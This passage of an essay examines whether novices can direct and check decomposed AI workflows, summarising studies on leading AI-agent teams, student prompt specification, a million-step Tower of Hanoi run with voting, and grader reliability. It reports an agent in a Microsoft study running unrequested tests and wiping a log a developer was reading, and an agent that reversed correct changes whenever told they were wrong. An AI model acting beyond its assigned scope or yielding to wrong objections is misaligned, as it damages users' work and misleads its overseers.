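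*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) studied a task that required more directing. Each of the 249 participants led teams of three AI agents and teams of three humans through a series of puzzles. In one puzzle, the team had to find out why a machine had broken down. Each member held different clues, so the leader had to question the others before dividing 100 points among five possible causes.

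Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, while those one standard deviation below solved 10%. When the clues left two causes equally likely, the correct answer was to give each 50 points. A typical poor leader gave one of them 28 points and every other option 18, which is close to guessing. The good leaders asked more questions but didn't write more. Leaders who did well with AI agents generally also did well with people (the correlation was 0.81 after correcting for measurement error).

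Replacing an average leader with a good one raised the team's score by about 0.65 standard deviations. The effect was still about 0.55 when Weidmann and colleagues controlled for the leader's puzzle-solving skill, fluid intelligence and typing speed. The ratio of the squares of these figures implies that about 72% of the variance between leaders remained. Leading a team well therefore seems to be a largely different skill from solving the puzzle oneself. Even so, leaders' own puzzle-solving skill was the best single predictor of their total contribution.

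The experiment only partly matches decomposed workflows because the agents held the clues and the leader had to get them by asking questions. In the cargo-bike report, by contrast, the analyst has the clue about Manufacturer F and must realise that the model needs it. Good leaders' habit of asking questions may still help, for instance when the analyst asks the model to list its assumptions.

### Students who left out the rounding

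A study of programming students comes closer to specification writing. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken exactly one programming course. For each problem, a student saw a function's name and a few examples of what it should return, then described the function in words. A model wrote the code from the name and description, without seeing the examples. The software ran the code on the examples and showed the student which ones failed, and the student could try again.

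One function had to calculate a grocery bill with sales tax. In the example, the groceries cost $14.43 and 7% tax brought the total to 15.4401, but the required answer was 15.44. One student described the whole calculation but forgot to mention rounding, noticed the failure, added a sentence about two decimal places and succeeded. Another also left out the rounding, but reworded parts of the description that were already clear and gave up after four attempts.

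Experienced teachers listed the facts, or "clues", that a good description of each function contained. Students whose final prompt had every clue succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 40% for those who left out at least one. Wording mattered much less. Lucchetti and colleagues tried 65 substitutions of technical terms, and replacing the students' loose terms with standard ones never reliably improved the results.

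These students lacked skill in selecting what to say. They could infer the facts from the examples, and the functions were typical exercises for a first programming course. Some of the students could presumably have written the functions themselves, although the study didn't test this. If so, being able to do a small task isn't enough to specify it, which counts against a simple form of the skill claim.

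The experiment had no group of experienced programmers, so it can't show how much better they would have done. The students also wrote for an early-2023 model, which needed explicit instructions for many things that a current model would infer. Current models would probably round a bill to the nearest cent without instructions, but they are still unlikely to guess facts unrelated to common practice.

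### A million calls and two rules

A decomposer can make each call so simple that almost any model can do it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, made them all without a mistake, using separate calls for each move.

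The prompt for each call contained the rules of the puzzle, the positions of all the disks, the previous move, and a procedure for choosing the next one:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

Anyone who follows these two rules will solve the puzzle without planning. The calls had to read the positions correctly, apply a rule and write the new positions for the next call. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a computer program could do the same. They deliberately supplied the strategy to test whether models can carry out a plan reliably, separately from whether they can think of one.

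Carrying it out was still difficult. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a chain of single calls would have practically no chance of getting through a million moves. The researchers therefore asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, errors are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of completing *s* moves without a mistake is

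**[1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*]^(−*s*)**

With *p* = 0.999 and a lead of three votes, the calculated chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle is 99.9%. With *p* = 0.99, it is only 34%. The system also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because such answers were more often wrong in early tests.

The run is an extreme case of how little specification labour a call can need, because every call used the same template. Even if the template had taken a full week to write, that would average about 0.14 seconds per move. The cargo-bike analyst can't expect so little writing time per call, because the calls about prices, dealers and safety rules need different instructions.

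Somebody had to supply the two rules, but a novice could have got them by asking a model, since models usually suggest this same strategy when nobody gives them one. However, the strategy works only for an even number of disks. With 19 disks, the same rules would produce 524,287 legal moves and leave the stack on the wrong peg. The model would have followed its instructions on every call, and a person inspecting the moves one by one would have found no errors. Trying the rules on three disks first would reveal the fault in seven moves, which takes caution more than expertise.

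This treatment works poorly on some puzzles even when the prompt contains the right strategy. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used one in which a player has to swap two rows of counters by sliding and jumping. With 12 counters on each side, the solution takes 168 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini never completed it with one call per move, and voting raised its success rate to only 16%. The model handled most moves almost perfectly but was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. By the formula, a model that is right 40% of the time wins a three-vote race only 23% of the time.

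Pushkin and Abbé raised the model's success rate to 56% by letting it look eight moves ahead wherever its answers disagreed. The difficult moves were largely different for different models, so a decomposer who knew the puzzle well still wouldn't know where to expect them. Somebody would have to test the model on sample moves. A decomposer may also need this kind of knowledge, which a professional who has never worked with the model doesn't have.

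### Whether a novice can recognise good work

A common reply to the skill claim is that the decomposer only has to recognise good work, which is easier than producing it. This is true of some parts of the cargo-bike report. Finding the price of an obscure Dutch model may take 20 minutes, but confirming it by clicking a link takes a few seconds.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* provides some evidence that contractors are closer to a project's maintainers in speed when judging work than when doing it. Contractors took 8 minutes on average to grade a solution, about twice the 3.5 minutes that maintainers took. Producing a solution took the contractors 69 to 113 minutes, and they were 5 to 18 times slower at it than maintainers.

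The contractors' grades were much less consistent, however, with correlations of 50% to 60%, compared with 88% to 91% for maintainers. If these figures compare pairs of graders, two maintainers' grades shared about four-fifths of their variation, and two contractors' grades only a quarter to a third. Outsiders could check work in less time than they needed to produce it, but reliable checking still depended on knowing the project.

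How easily someone recognizes an error also depends on the error. Anyone can see that a link is broken or a column is empty. Someone who has done market research will notice that a launch price is unusually low, and someone who works for the client will notice Manufacturer F. An outside expert and a junior employee checking the same table would therefore each catch errors that the other missed. Some errors can't be seen in any single answer, such as the 19-disk strategy or a missing manufacturer that no other call mentions.

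Besides recognising that an output is wrong, people who direct AI must work out why. The software flagged failures for the programming students, yet many kept changing their prompts without changing the result. Students who fell into such a loop eventually succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% for those who never did. In 90% of the loops, the prompt lacked at least one clue, and the students couldn't tell which fact was missing.

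The Microsoft developers also often did more than judge the agent's work. They solved 11 of the 14 issues for which they wrote some code by hand and 5 of the 15 for which they wrote none. In 10 of the 14 cases, they only edited what the agent had produced. The difference in success may again partly reflect which issues were easier to finish. But someone with the skill to correct a nearly right answer doesn't have to reject it.

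A novice can't rely on the model to settle doubtful cases either. One developer in Kumar and colleagues' study lost confidence in the agent because it reversed its changes whenever it was told they were wrong. This does little harm when an expert objects, because the expert is usually right, but a novice who objects to a correct price may end up with a wrong one in the table. Another developer avoided this by asking open questions, such as whether a change had any negative consequences, and discovered new problems in the code. The cargo-bike analyst could ask "Which of these prices are you least sure of?" without knowing the answer.

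### What an unskilled person's checks are worth

Suppose three of the cargo-bike report's twelve answers are wrong, which is roughly the failure rate in *AM-Bench* when instructions were complete. The value of checking depends on how many of the three wrong answers a person catches and how many of the nine right answers they mistakenly reject. The percentages in this table are invented.

| | Skilled checker | Unskilled checker |
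|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 90% | 50% |
| Right answers rejected | 5% | 20% |
| Errors left in the report | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Right answers sent back | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| Extra time per error caught | 94 min | 170 min |

The last row shows the extra minutes per error caught, based on the 255 minutes that splitting the task added in the earlier comparison with whole-task delegation. This calculation favors decomposition because it assumes that a review of the finished report would have caught none of these errors and that whoever catches an error can get it fixed. On these figures, the unskilled checker still helps, but each error caught takes nearly twice as many extra minutes as with the skilled checker. A person who rejected right and wrong answers equally often would add nothing, however carefully they read them.

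The safety argument for decomposed workflows is weaker when the decomposer is a novice. Ought argued for supervising each step on the assumption that supervisors can judge the steps. Approvals from someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one look the same in the records as an expert's. They may even do harm if a manager trusts the report more because a person checked every part.

Some of the protection doesn't depend on the checker's judgement. Meyerson and colleagues argue that a step with a narrow purpose lets people strictly limit what the model sees and can affect. A price call with no access to email can't contact a dealer, whoever reads its answer. During the Microsoft study, the agent ran tests that nobody asked for and wiped a log that a developer was reading. A call with permission only to read files couldn't have done that. People can also restrict an agent that handles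 the whole task, but it must have every permission that any part of the task requires.

Skilled people can also do part of the checking in advance. A market researcher could spend an hour writing tests for the price table, such as flagging any model that costs less than half as much as its closest rival. A junior employee could then apply them to every report without the researcher present, just as the hydrologist who wrote the flood guide didn't have to run the calls. The employee, who knows the client, would still have to look for companies that don't belong on the list.

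A firm can test its checkers by planting errors in answers it has already verified. If someone removes the VAT from six prices and a new analyst misses four of them, the firm shouldn't let that analyst approve the price table alone. The test takes perhaps half an hour to prepare, but whoever prepares it has to know what a wrong price looks like.
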